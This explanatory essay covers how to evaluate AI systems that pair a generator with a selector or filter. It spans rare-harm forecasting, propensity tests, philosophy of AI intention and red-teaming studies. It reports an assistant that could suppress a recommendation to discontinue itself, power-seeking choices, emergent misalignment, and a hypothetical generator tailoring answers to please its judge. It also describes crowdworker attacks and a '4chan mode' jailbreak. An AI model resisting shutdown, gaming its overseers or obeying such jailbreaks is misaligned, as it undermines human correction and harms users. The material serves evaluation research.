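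### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Even with full access to the generator, an evaluator can't find some failures by sampling because they are too rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies harmful outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of one in a billion takes three billion clean answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) make the search more efficient. They use the model's internal activity to identify partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event, and repeatedly shift the sampling budget towards them.

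In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They use each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows a given behaviour. Evaluators can measure this probability even when it is tiny, from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens or by sampling many answers. They can then use the highest elicitation probability among 100 prompts to help estimate the highest among 100,000.

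The method can forecast how likely the worst prompt in a larger set is to elicit a behaviour, even if no one has observed that behaviour. It converts each elicitation probability q into a score, −log(−log q), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the test to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log q for the worst prompt by a constant factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460, for the worst in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

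The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several of Anthropic's Claude models. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while the simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. In a separate experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and forecast how likely the worst would be to make Claude choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in a multiple-choice question. These forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average.

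These forecasts assume that deployment brings more prompts of the same kind as the test, and they have been checked only up to a thousandfold increase. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts labelled as toxic, forecasting the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. Forecasts can be too low when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test missed. In one of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. If the model responds quite differently to attacks and ordinary prompts, no method of extrapolating from the ordinary prompts can predict the result.

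Forecasting how often a system with a selector will fail depends mostly on the prompts where its generator fails most often. If the generator fails 30% of the time on a prompt, a perfect selector with 16 candidates reduces the failure rate to about four in a billion. If the generator fails 95% of the time, users still see a failure 44% of the time. When a safety test reports only the average failure rate, readers can't tell how many prompts have failure rates that high.

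### Measuring propensities

A failure rate describes one behaviour. Several research groups have tried to measure broader tendencies, which they call propensities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, distinguish propensities from capabilities. A model that knows how to help someone develop a bioweapon but refrains from doing so has the capability but not the propensity.

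Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, adapted the statistics of exam results to propensities. In a standard exam model, more ability always means a better chance of success. Too much caution, however, can be as harmful as too little, so they gave each task a band of propensity levels that lead to success:

P(success) = K × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

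Here θ is the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the band, a sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and K scales the peak to 1. As before, the function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, the model must choose the pot with more money. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to failure. If the blue pot holds $200, the band is much wider. The researchers find the θ that best fits a model's results on many such tasks.

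One study measured four propensities in twelve models: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and the tendency to answer without knowing. It tested each model without a system prompt and with seven system prompts designed to push it from one extreme to the other. Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion on a scale from −3 to +3, which makes it strongly risk-seeking. In most cases the measured propensity closely followed the prompt. A tendency that one line of instructions can reverse is a real default, but it is weaker evidence of a stable value than a tendency that persists despite such instructions.

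The propensities helped a little in predicting which questions a model would get right. The researchers measured this by the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing gives 0.5. On a set of questions where half had no answer in the accompanying text, using propensities as well as capabilities raised this chance from about 0.67 to 0.69. On six existing benchmarks, the gain was 0.019 when the predictor had not trained on the benchmark being tested, and close to zero when it had.

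Applying the same test to a system with a selector would measure the generator and selector together. A generator that picks the right option 30% of the time includes it at least once in 16 candidates 99.7% of the time. If the selector recognised the right option, the estimated θ would fall inside nearly every task's band, whatever the generator's own tendency.

In October 2026 members of the same group published a much larger set of materials, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026). It has 8,376 multiple-choice items covering 28 propensities, including need for power, altruism, conformity and Machiavellianism. They have not yet used it to measure any model. A language model wrote each item with an intended band, and a second language model judged the band without seeing the first one's label. The two bands were identical for 30.5% of items and within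 one level of each other at both ends for 83.2%. The items are therefore reasonably consistent, but Romero, Li and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the correct band. No one yet knows whether a high score for need for power predicts anything a model does.

Researchers who study rarer and more worrying behaviour also have a selection problem. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, put 23 models in eleven simulated settings. In one, an assistant that sorted a chief executive's messages could suppress a recommendation to discontinue the AI. The first versions of the settings typically produced no bad behaviour, so the team altered them until some appeared. This makes the absolute rates hard to interpret, because the team had in effect selected the prompts. Such tuning can also create false patterns.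 If a researcher adjusts a scenario containing a threat to the AI until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall simply because the scenario is no longer the tuned one. To limit this, the team tested their alterations on randomly chosen models and versions of each setting.

They also focused on relative effects, measuring how much each change in the setting multiplied the odds of bad behaviour. Threats, goal conflicts and other features that would matter to a strategic agent explained about as much of the behaviour as features that would not, such as irrelevant filler text. Odds are also useful when a filter is present, because the filter multiplies the odds of a bad answer by a fixed factor. If the filter's error rates stay the same, a change that doubles the generator's odds also doubles the visible odds. An outsider could therefore find out what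 raises the generator's failure rate even without being able to recover the rate itself. Best-of-N selection distorts the comparison. With a perfect selector and 16 candidates, an increase in the generator's failure rate from 50% to 60% multiplies visible failures by about 18.

### Questionnaires and agents

Many propensity tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers are poor evidence of how an AI agent behaves, where an agent is a language model inside software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. To infer one from the other, a researcher has to assume that the model's answers carry over to its conduct in that software, and they find four reasons for doubt:

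- An agent's input is a long stream of emails, files and chat messages in which nobody points out the moral issue, whereas a questionnaire states it outright.
- An agent composes its own actions, whereas most questionnaires offer a few fixed options.
- An agent receives feedback and adapts to it, so a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful one.
- The surrounding software adds memory and planning, which change how the model processes a situation.

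Their most direct evidence comes from earlier studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out when acting as agents. They call the evidence preliminary and the question open. It shows that rates of bad behaviour differ between the two settings, but the models that answer best could still be the ones that behave best. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found gains in prediction, but they used written questions both to measure the propensities and to test the predictions, so their results do not answer the question.

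In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tried to measure behaviour more directly by testing 24 models in 904 scenarios. Many scenarios included several turns of conversation, simulated tools and a downside to behaving well, such as having to admit a mistake. Pass rates ranged from 43% to 90%, and models that did well in one category tended to do well in others. That consistency is some evidence of a stable tendency, though the tools were simulated and a language model did the scoring. Its scores correlated well with those of human raters (0.84), but the model and the raters often gave different reasons for their scores, especially for failures.

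### One try and many tries

Software and mathematics benchmarks often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If a model succeeds c times in n attempts, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, the estimated chance of success is 10% in one try and 45% in at least one of five. With no successes the estimate is zero for any k, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that this does not prove the true probability is zero. After 20 failures, the 95% upper limit is still 14% for one try and 53% for five.

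*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses success in at least one of three tries to measure capability, the average success rate of single tries to measure expected performance, and success in all three tries to measure reliability. These measures can differ widely. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of tasks but every time on only 18%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success rate but second by the share of tasks it completed every time.

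For alignment, the event to count is often a harmful answer instead of a success. Suppose a generator gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt 1% of the time:

| Who is asking | Chance of getting a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| A user who asks once | 1% |
| A user who asks 100 times, hoping for one | 63% |
| A user of a system with a perfect selector and 16 candidates | 1 in 10³² |

The same model generates the answers in every row. The person who asks 100 times is also a selector, but keeps harmful answers instead of discarding them. The one-try rate is the best guide to what the model tends to do. The any-of-100 rate shows what a determined person can get out of it. The last row mainly shows how well the selector works.

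A single harmful answer in many tries doesn't show how a model usually behaves. At ordinary sampling settings, a language model gives some probability to an enormous range of texts. For any behaviour with a probability above zero, the chance of seeing it at least once approaches 100% as the number of tries, k, grows. With enough tries, a model that almost never gives harmful answers and one that often does would both almost certainly produce at least one. Checking for at least one harmful answer in k tries is therefore informative about a model's tendencies only if k is small or the evaluator reports how the result changes with k.

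When one failure would be catastrophic, however, the relevant measure is the any-of-k rate, with k set to the number of outputs in the whole deployment. Jones and colleagues also forecast this rate, which they call aggregate risk, and found that it can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce the behaviour. A developer could then truthfully report both that the model almost always refuses and that someone will almost certainly obtain the instructions.

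## Philosophical arguments about who intends a selected answer

Failure rates and propensity scores describe what a generator or a system tends to do, but they don't settle whether anything in the system wants or means the answer that reaches the user. Long before chatbots existed, philosophers debated tendencies that never show in behavior and inventors whose only contribution is choosing. Several of those arguments apply to selected answers, though most need some adjustment.

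### A glass packed in foam

People who post a glass packed in foam still write "fragile" on the box, although the glass would not break if someone dropped it. The glass therefore doesn't fit the obvious definition of fragility, that a fragile thing would break if dropped. Mark Johnston, in a 1992 paper on colour, described the packing as masking the fragility, because the glass keeps its disposition while the foam stops it from showing. Alexander Bird made a similar point in 1998 about poisons, which remain poisonous even when the person who swallows them has taken an antidote.

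An output filter works like foam packed around a glass. The glass is still fragile, but the packed box can fall downstairs without harm. Similarly, if a filter blocks the 5% of candidates that contain an insult, the generator is still disposed to write insults, but the system that includes both generator and filter is not disposed to insult its users. Because the generator and the system are different objects, two people who disagree about whether "the AI" is rude may both be right, one about the generator and the other about the system.

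However, the foam analogy understates the evidence about the generator. Foam prevents the glass from breaking, whereas a filter discards insults the generator has already written. A closer comparison is a cook who burns one dish in twenty, in a kitchen where someone checks every plate. The guests never see the burnt dishes, but the bin contains many of them. An instruction in the system prompt to be polite is more like the foam, because it can stop the generator from writing insults at all, and the insults return if the developer deletes it.

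### Safety training as packing inside the glass

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a critic could object that this training is also a mask, but one inside the weights. There is some evidence for this. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) cites an argument by Raphaël Millière that current training methods give models shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt, and no real capacity to deliberate about norms. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it adopt a broadly "evil" persona on unrelated topics. If so little training can bring out that persona, much of it was probably already in the weights.

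The critic concludes that a filtered system and a safety-trained model both consist of something badly behaved with something else added around it, so it is arbitrary to call only the filtered system's good behaviour superficial. This objection is stronger because selection and training are nearly equivalent, in that they can produce the same answers equally often.

Philosophers disagree about whether an object can mask its own dispositions. Sungho Choi has argued that it can't, while Randolph Clarke and Lauren Ashwell have defended cases in which it does. Safety training could resemble either of two ways of making safety glass. Manufacturers toughen glass by heating it and cooling it quickly, which changes the stresses throughout the sheet, and nobody thinks of the result as ordinary glass with its fragility masked. They laminate glass by bonding a plastic layer between two sheets, which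 may be ordinary glass and crack like any other. Safety training is a mask, like the plastic layer, if the weights contain a separable part whose removal would restore the old behaviour, and researchers can investigate whether they do.

Another way to compare cases is by how much it takes to bring a behaviour back. If a filter blocks the behaviour, the developer only has to disconnect a component. If a prompt instruction suppresses it, the developer only has to delete a line. Bringing back a behaviour suppressed by safety training may take a cleverly worded request, or it may take thousands of new training examples. The less it takes, the stronger the case that the behaviour was there all along. By this measure, filtering and training differ in degree, and a shallowly trained model may be no better than a filtered one. So the critic is right that a good tendency isn't genuine merely because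 it is in the weights. But the objection gives no reason to think better of the filtered system's generator, which still produces the insults that the filter discards.

The objection also proves too much if it counts all later training as packing around the model's true character. That would leave only the base model, which has learned just to continue text plausibly. It will continue an insult with an insult and a sermon with a sermon, and there is little reason to take either as its true character.

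### Desires in the generator, the selector and the system

A disposition alone is not a desire or an intention, since a glass is disposed to break but doesn't want to. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses one account of what more is needed. According to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation is accurate and yields easily derived predictions in a wide range of circumstances. "The apple wants to reach the ground" is easy to apply but doesn't predict when an apple will fall. "She wants coffee" predicts that she will buy a cup, that she won't want more after drinking a lot, and that she may want another tomorrow.

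The system described earlier refuses a dangerous request 99.998% of the time, although its generator complies half the time, because its selector always picks a refusal over a compliant answer. A desire not to help with such requests explains the system's behaviour very well, but it predicts the generator's behaviour no better than a coin toss would. An interpretationist could therefore hold that the system wants to refuse and the generator does not, even though the generator wrote every word of the refusal.

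Whether the selector has this desire depends on how it works. Lederman and Mahowald deny that ELIZA, an early chatbot, has beliefs, because treating it as a table of stored replies predicts its behaviour better, including its mistakes. A filter that blocks a list of words is similar, since the list predicts everything it does. A reward model built from a language model has no such list, and the best way to predict its scores may be to consider what it favours.

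Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, sets aside whether such attitudes are real. For Chalmers, a system has a quasi-desire if people can interpret its behaviour as showing that desire, whatever is happening inside it. Quasi-desires are therefore common. In a passage quoted by Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers says that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map is interpretable as desiring to cross the apartment. Congdon objects that a term this broad leaves us little better off than before. For selected answers, though, the breadth is useful because the same word applies to a generator, a word filter and a whole system. We can say that the filter quasi-desires polite answers and the generator doesn't, without deciding whether either has a mind.

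Dispositionalism is a closely related view. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, in which desiring something means tending to do whatever would achieve it if one's beliefs were true. The argument about masks is relevant here because, if a generator's disposition to write harmful answers amounts to a desire, blocking the answers does not remove it.

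Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the view to language agents, which combine a language model with files that store memories, goals and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, an agent with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute the desire for a party to the agent as a whole, and compare its language model to a cerebral cortex. If files can be part of what has the desire, there is no obvious reason to exclude a selector. Some dispositionalists also require a disposition to have conscious experiences, and for them a system without consciousness would at most be a borderline case.

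### Selection can create stability

Goldstein and Levinstein set a demanding condition for attributing desires to a model. Its outputs must be stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. A slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, and they call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so an agent playing chess would want to win but have no interest in a poem that another agent wrote the day before. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain outputs that look inconsistent. They consider the evidence inconclusive.

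Selection makes this condition easier to meet. The generator complies with the dangerous request half the time, which is as unstable as it could be, while the system that selects among its outputs almost always responds the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein think that questions about dispositions to act apply primarily to chatbots and secondarily to the language models inside them. By that standard, the system could have a goal that its generator lacks.

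However, the stability may be narrow. If the selector recognises refusals in English but not in Welsh, the system will refuse reliably in English and about half the time in Welsh. A person who objected to helping with the request would object in both languages. Stability is therefore stronger evidence of a goal when it extends to prompts the selector's designers did not have in mind.

A selector can also make a consistent generator look inconsistent. For example, a medical chatbot might have a filter that blocks any statement that a patient is probably healthy but lets recommendations through. Users will see the chatbot warn patients that they may be ill and then advise them not to bother with a test. They might accuse the model of lying, but the filter removed the statements that matched the advice.

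### Who means the words?

A more sceptical position is that the generator has no intentions at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain kinds of intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.

Lederman and Mahowald present a difficulty for such views. In their example, someone asks a model for a story that gives a historical figure a new name, and the model calls Robespierre "Marion Starlight". The name seems to refer to Robespierre, and on a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether a human, such as the person who wrote the prompt, could have supplied this intention. But they think the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same prompt.

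The same reasoning suggests that the selector doesn't supply the intention either. If 16 candidates contain 16 invented names, each name already seems to refer to Robespierre before the selector chooses one for its sound. Choosing at random would not change what the name refers to. So either the intention belongs to the generator, the name needs no intention, or the name does not really refer to anyone.

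A person who picks one of several generated replies and sends it as her own message intends to tell the recipient something. Her intention can give the words a meaning even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about the model.

### Twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, propose thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. We can then describe the character as wanting or believing things without attributing to the model human characteristics it lacks. Their best-known example is a game of twenty questions. The chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. A human player would normally have chosen one object at the start,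 but the chatbot was committed only to the answers it had already given.

Suppose that, at the end of a game, the generator would say "otter" 50% of the time, "beaver" 30% and "seal" 20%. If the selector picks the shortest word from 16 candidates, the player will see "seal" 97% of the time. The answer isn't fixed until the selector picks it, but a player who replayed the game many times from the same point might conclude that the chatbot had been thinking of a seal all along.

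In the essay *"Yes, and" mode*, Stafford concludes from the game that an AI's personality and intentions exist only in the performance, with no coherent essence underneath. This goes further than the example supports. All three answers are furry animals that swim, because the generator kept to the rules and to its earlier replies. A selector could not have made it say "stapler". If every regenerated answer shares a feature, that feature must come from the generator and the prompt. Chance or a selector can decide only where the answers differ. By the same reasoning, if all 100 candidates refuse a request in different words, the refusal comes from the generator and the selector has chosen only the wording.

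Models that reason before they answer can also settle on an answer before writing the final reply. If the hidden reasoning already contains the word "otter", regenerating only the final reply will probably give "otter" again, while regenerating the reasoning as well could produce another animal.

### Predicting answers from beliefs

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict what they do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease and should be tested, whether a certain player in a hidden-role game is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They asked 16 questions about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

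They then tried to explain all 16 answers with one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z),

where logit(x) is log(x/(1 − x)), and a and b are constants for each question, with b above zero. A model with a stronger belief should therefore say yes more often. If the model has coherent beliefs, a value of z inferred from some of its answers should predict the others.

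For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of outcomes in the right order about 80–95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They remained accurate for types of decision and subject areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. In the best models, the probability a model gave when asked had over 90% of the predictive value of the inferred belief. Weaker models were less predictable, and often needed a higher probability to act when the same decision was framed as a bet.

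These results fit Lederman and Mahowald's criteria well, since a single number gives accurate predictions in new circumstances. They are good evidence that interpretationists can attribute beliefs to capable models. But they concern beliefs about facts in one-off decisions, and a model can have a coherent view of who the werewolf is without stable desires.

Smolin and Wilder also studied whether beliefs belong to a model in general or to a particular run of it. The models Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 reasoned about each case five separate times and gave several probability estimates after each. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case depended on which reasoning the model had written.

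A selector that chooses between candidates with different reasoning is choosing between different beliefs. If the winner's reasoning stays in the conversation, the choice also changes what the system goes on to believe. Suppose the candidates' estimates of some probability follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the selector picks the highest of 16. The winning estimate will be about 18 points above the average. If half of the variance comes from the reasoning, a fresh estimate based on the winner's reasoning should still be about 9 points above the average.

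### One speaker or sixteen

Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates for who holds the belief, including the model, defined by its weights, and the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation. They argue that a virtual instance has more continuity than its transcript suggests, because the model stores internal signals as it processes each token and can use them later. To predict the token after the first hundred, Llama 3 70B uses 64,000 separate streams of these signals, each carrying 128 numbers.

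Sixteen candidates share these signals up to the end of the prompt, and then each builds up its own. If we treat the model as the speaker, best-of-16 is like choosing one of sixteen things the same speaker said. If we treat the virtual instance as the speaker, it is more like splitting one speaker into sixteen and choosing which of them the user will meet. The winner's values may then be entirely its own, even though the selector chose which values the user encounters.

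Chalmers instead identifies the speaker with a thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the last, even if they run on different models. Discarded candidates never enter the conversation that the next instance takes over, so on this view the user's conversation partner could be perfectly polite even if the generator often writes insults that the filter discards. This may be adequate for a user deciding whether to trust her conversation partner, but it would not be for a developer deciding whether to use the generator without its filter.

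Beckmann and Butlin also propose views in which the mind belongs partly to a persona, a character that the model adopts. A generator may be able to adopt several personas, and a selector that consistently favours one can make it look as if the generator has only that one.

### The one who makes combinations and the one who chooses

The poet Paul Valéry remarked that it takes two to invent anything. One makes combinations, and the other recognises which are important and chooses them. Valéry thought genius owed much more to the chooser. The two may be the same person, as when a composer tries out tunes at the piano and keeps one in fifty.

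Daniel Dennett took up the remark in the 1970s and proposed a similar model of human decisions. One process brings considerations to mind, partly at random, and the person rejects some and weighs the rest. A decision can then be the person's own even though chance affected what came to mind. If Dennett is right, partial randomness in the generator doesn't count against attributing a selected answer to the whole system.

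In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores typed conversations. Its programmers go through every possible conversation of a certain length and keep only those in which one side's replies are sensible. Whenever someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and gives the next reply. It could pass for an intelligent person, but Block thought that it had no intelligence of its own and showed only that of its programmers.

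Block's programmers do far more selecting than a reward model does, so his verdict does not imply that whoever selects an answer deserves the credit for it. On a keyboard with 32 symbols, a text of 1,000 characters takes 5,000 bits to specify. English carries roughly one bit per character, so choosing among sensible texts takes only about 1,000 bits. The programmers supplied the other 4,000 or so by removing the nonsense. When a selector chooses among 16 candidates, the generator has already removed nearly all the nonsense, and the choice supplies at most 4 bits.

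Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that language models aren't literally machines of Block's kind. They can memorise only some of their training text, and they also produce text that isn't in it. The ability to write sensibly therefore belongs more to a language model generating candidates than it does to Block's machine.

Block's argument does apply to the narrower question of who chose between refusing and complying. If a generator produces refusals and compliant answers equally often, and a selector always picks refusals, the selector made the choice. If the selector is only a list of banned phrases, Block would presumably credit whoever wrote the list.

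### Changing the consequences

Some AI researchers define agency and intention by how a system's behaviour would change in different circumstances. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, describes agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will keep turning it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is one. The same is true of a word filter, which would keep blocking a banned word that had become harmless until somebody edited the list.

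*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a related definition of intention. The test is to change the prompt so that an outcome will happen anyway, then sample a new answer. If the new answer is meaningfully different, the model intended the outcome. In the paper's example, a user reports having a heart attack and GPT-4 advises calling an ambulance. If the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 advises taking aspirin instead, so by this definition it intended the user to call an ambulance.

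A model that answers at random would also change its answer often, so Ward and colleagues tested how consistently models adapt across many multiple-choice questions about helpful and harmless outcomes. GPT-4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and the largest Mistral and Llama models had nearly perfect scores, so a language model can meet this definition without a separate selector.

Other systems might meet this definition because of their selector. Suppose a weaker generator recommends an ambulance 60% of the time and aspirin 40%, whether or not an ambulance is already coming. A reward model that reads the whole conversation scores the ambulance answer higher when none is coming and the aspirin answer higher when one is. With 16 candidates, the system gives the higher-scoring answer more than 99.9% of the time in both cases. By this definition, the system intends the user to get an ambulance, but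 the generator does not. If a fixed rule that favours the word "ambulance" replaced the reward model, the system would recommend an ambulance even when one was already coming, and would no longer meet the definition.

### Replacing one component's aims at a time

Under these definitions, we change the circumstances and observe the system. To find out which component an answer depends on, we can instead keep the circumstances the same, replace the generator's aims, then the selector's, and see which replacement changes the answer.

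The result depends on the replacement. Reversing a selector's preferences shows how much power it could have, even if it currently chooses at random and contributes nothing. A neutral replacement better measures what a component contributes now. A neutral selector chooses at random, and a neutral generator could be one that writes cautious and reckless answers equally often. The table applies this to systems with 16 candidates, where a strict selector always prefers a cautious answer and a well-meaning generator writes one 95% of the time.

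| System | Cautious answers that users see | With a neutral generator | With a neutral selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent generator, strict selector | 99.998% | 99.998% | 50% |
| Well-meaning generator, random selector | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Well-meaning generator, strict selector | almost 100% | 99.998% | 95% |

When a strict selector chooses among an indifferent generator's answers, the caution in the chosen answer comes from the selector. The generator had to be able to write cautious answers, but it would be a mistake to praise it for the caution. When a selector chooses at random among a well-meaning generator's answers, the caution comes from the generator, and the selection step is irrelevant. Both systems are nearly always cautious, so a user who sees only the answers could hardly tell them apart.

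The last row shows a weakness of the test. Replacing both components reduces the rate to 50%, but replacing only one makes little difference because each is a backup for the other. Testing them one at a time might therefore suggest that neither is responsible. Game theorists have a standard way to divide credit in such cases, the Shapley value, which averages each contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could join. Starting from two neutral components, the well-meaning generator raises the rate by 45 percentage points if added first and by almost nothing if added second, for an average of about 22.5. The same calculation gives the strict selector about 27.5, so the two are responsible for the caution in roughly equal parts.

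#### A generator that tries to please the selector

So far, the generator's candidates have not depended on the selector. Now suppose the generator writes whatever it predicts the selector will choose. 95% of its candidates are cautious if it predicts that the selector prefers caution, and 5% are if it predicts a preference for recklessness.

If the developer secretly reverses the selector's preference from caution to recklessness, the generator will still write mostly cautious candidates. All 16 will be cautious 44% of the time, and the selector must then return a cautious answer that it scores poorly. If the generator learns of the change, almost every visible answer will be reckless. The selector's preference thus has most of its effect before selection. An observer who only compared candidates with selected answers would conclude that the selector had very little effect.

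The generator aims to be chosen, and caution is a means to that. The definition from Ward and colleagues suggests a way to detect this. The developer could tell the generator that users will see its answer whatever it says, so that being chosen is guaranteed. If the generator then becomes less cautious, it had been trying to be chosen. A generator that was cautious for other reasons would not change. The two might have given identical answers until then, so only the change in circumstances would distinguish them, and only if the generator believed the developer.

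In this case, the preference for caution also belongs to the selector and the desire to satisfy whoever is judging belongs to the generator, a division that percentages can't express. If the same generator later works under a reckless selector, or under none, it will keep that desire but not the preference for caution.

#### A user who regenerates until she is satisfied

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to leave her job, hoping it will say yes. The chatbot recommends leaving 20% of the time and staying the rest, and she presses "regenerate" until it recommends leaving. This takes five tries on average. If she had wanted it to recommend staying, it would have taken 1.25 tries on average.

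If someone asks a chatbot whether she should leave, and keeps asking until it gives the answer she wants, the final recommendation reflects her wishes, as long as the chatbot is willing to give both answers and she is patient enough. If she wanted the opposite answer, she would end up with the opposite advice. Switching to a chatbot that recommends leaving 80% of the time would change only the number of tries. That number is the only evidence she has left about what the chatbot tends to recommend.

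When a user regenerates a reply until she accepts one, she can take credit or blame for the features whose absence would have made her try again, but she didn't necessarily intend the rest. If she rejected four replies because they told her to stay in her job, then she chose the recommendation to leave. The fifth reply might also tell her to give no notice, or to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. Even though she selected that reply, the additional advice came from the generator unless she would have rejected a reply without it.

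## Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the selection

In real systems, researchers have also kept the generator and the prompts the same and changed only the selection.

### Sixteen replies to every attack

Anthropic ran an early experiment of this kind. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to red-team chatbots, that is, to try to provoke harmful replies so that developers can find weaknesses. The workers made 38,961 attacks, each a short conversation. At every turn the worker saw two replies and marked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers did not know which of four kinds of chatbot they were attacking:

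| Chatbot | How it produced replies |
|---|---|
| Plain | A language model that had seen one example conversation |
| Prompted | The same model after 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant |
| Selected | The prompted model wrote 16 replies, a reward model ranked them by harmlessness, and the worker saw the top two |
| Trained | The prompted model after reinforcement learning against the same reward model |

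Each kind came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (another word for weights).

The same generator wrote the replies for the prompted and selected chatbots, so comparing them isolates the effect of selection. Workers reported about as much success attacking the prompted chatbot as the plain one, so the 14 examples in its prompt had done little to protect it. The selected chatbot was the hardest of the four to attack at every model size. Its generator was still about as easy to provoke as a plain model, and the improvement came from discarding 14 of every 16 replies. A worker who judged the generator by this chatbot would have thought it much safer than it was.

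The team had the impression that the selected replies tended to be harmless by being evasive. This could happen even if the generator didn't write evasive replies often. Suppose 20% of its replies to some attack were evasive, and the reward model ranked all of these as the least harmful. Both replies on the worker's screen would then be evasive 86% of the time, compared with 4% for two unselected replies, so the chatbot would seem timid.

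The selector had an advantage in this experiment because it had learned from the mistakes the same kind of generator made when the same group of workers attacked it. Its training data consisted of the workers' choices between pairs of replies from the 52-billion-parameter prompted chatbot, which received 17,739 of the attacks. The result does not show how well the same reward model would screen replies from a different generator, or replies to a new style of attack. In informal testing, Anthropic's staff found one style that was absent from the workers' data. When they asked the trained chatbot to enter "4chan mode", named after an internet forum known for abuse, it produced offensive text.

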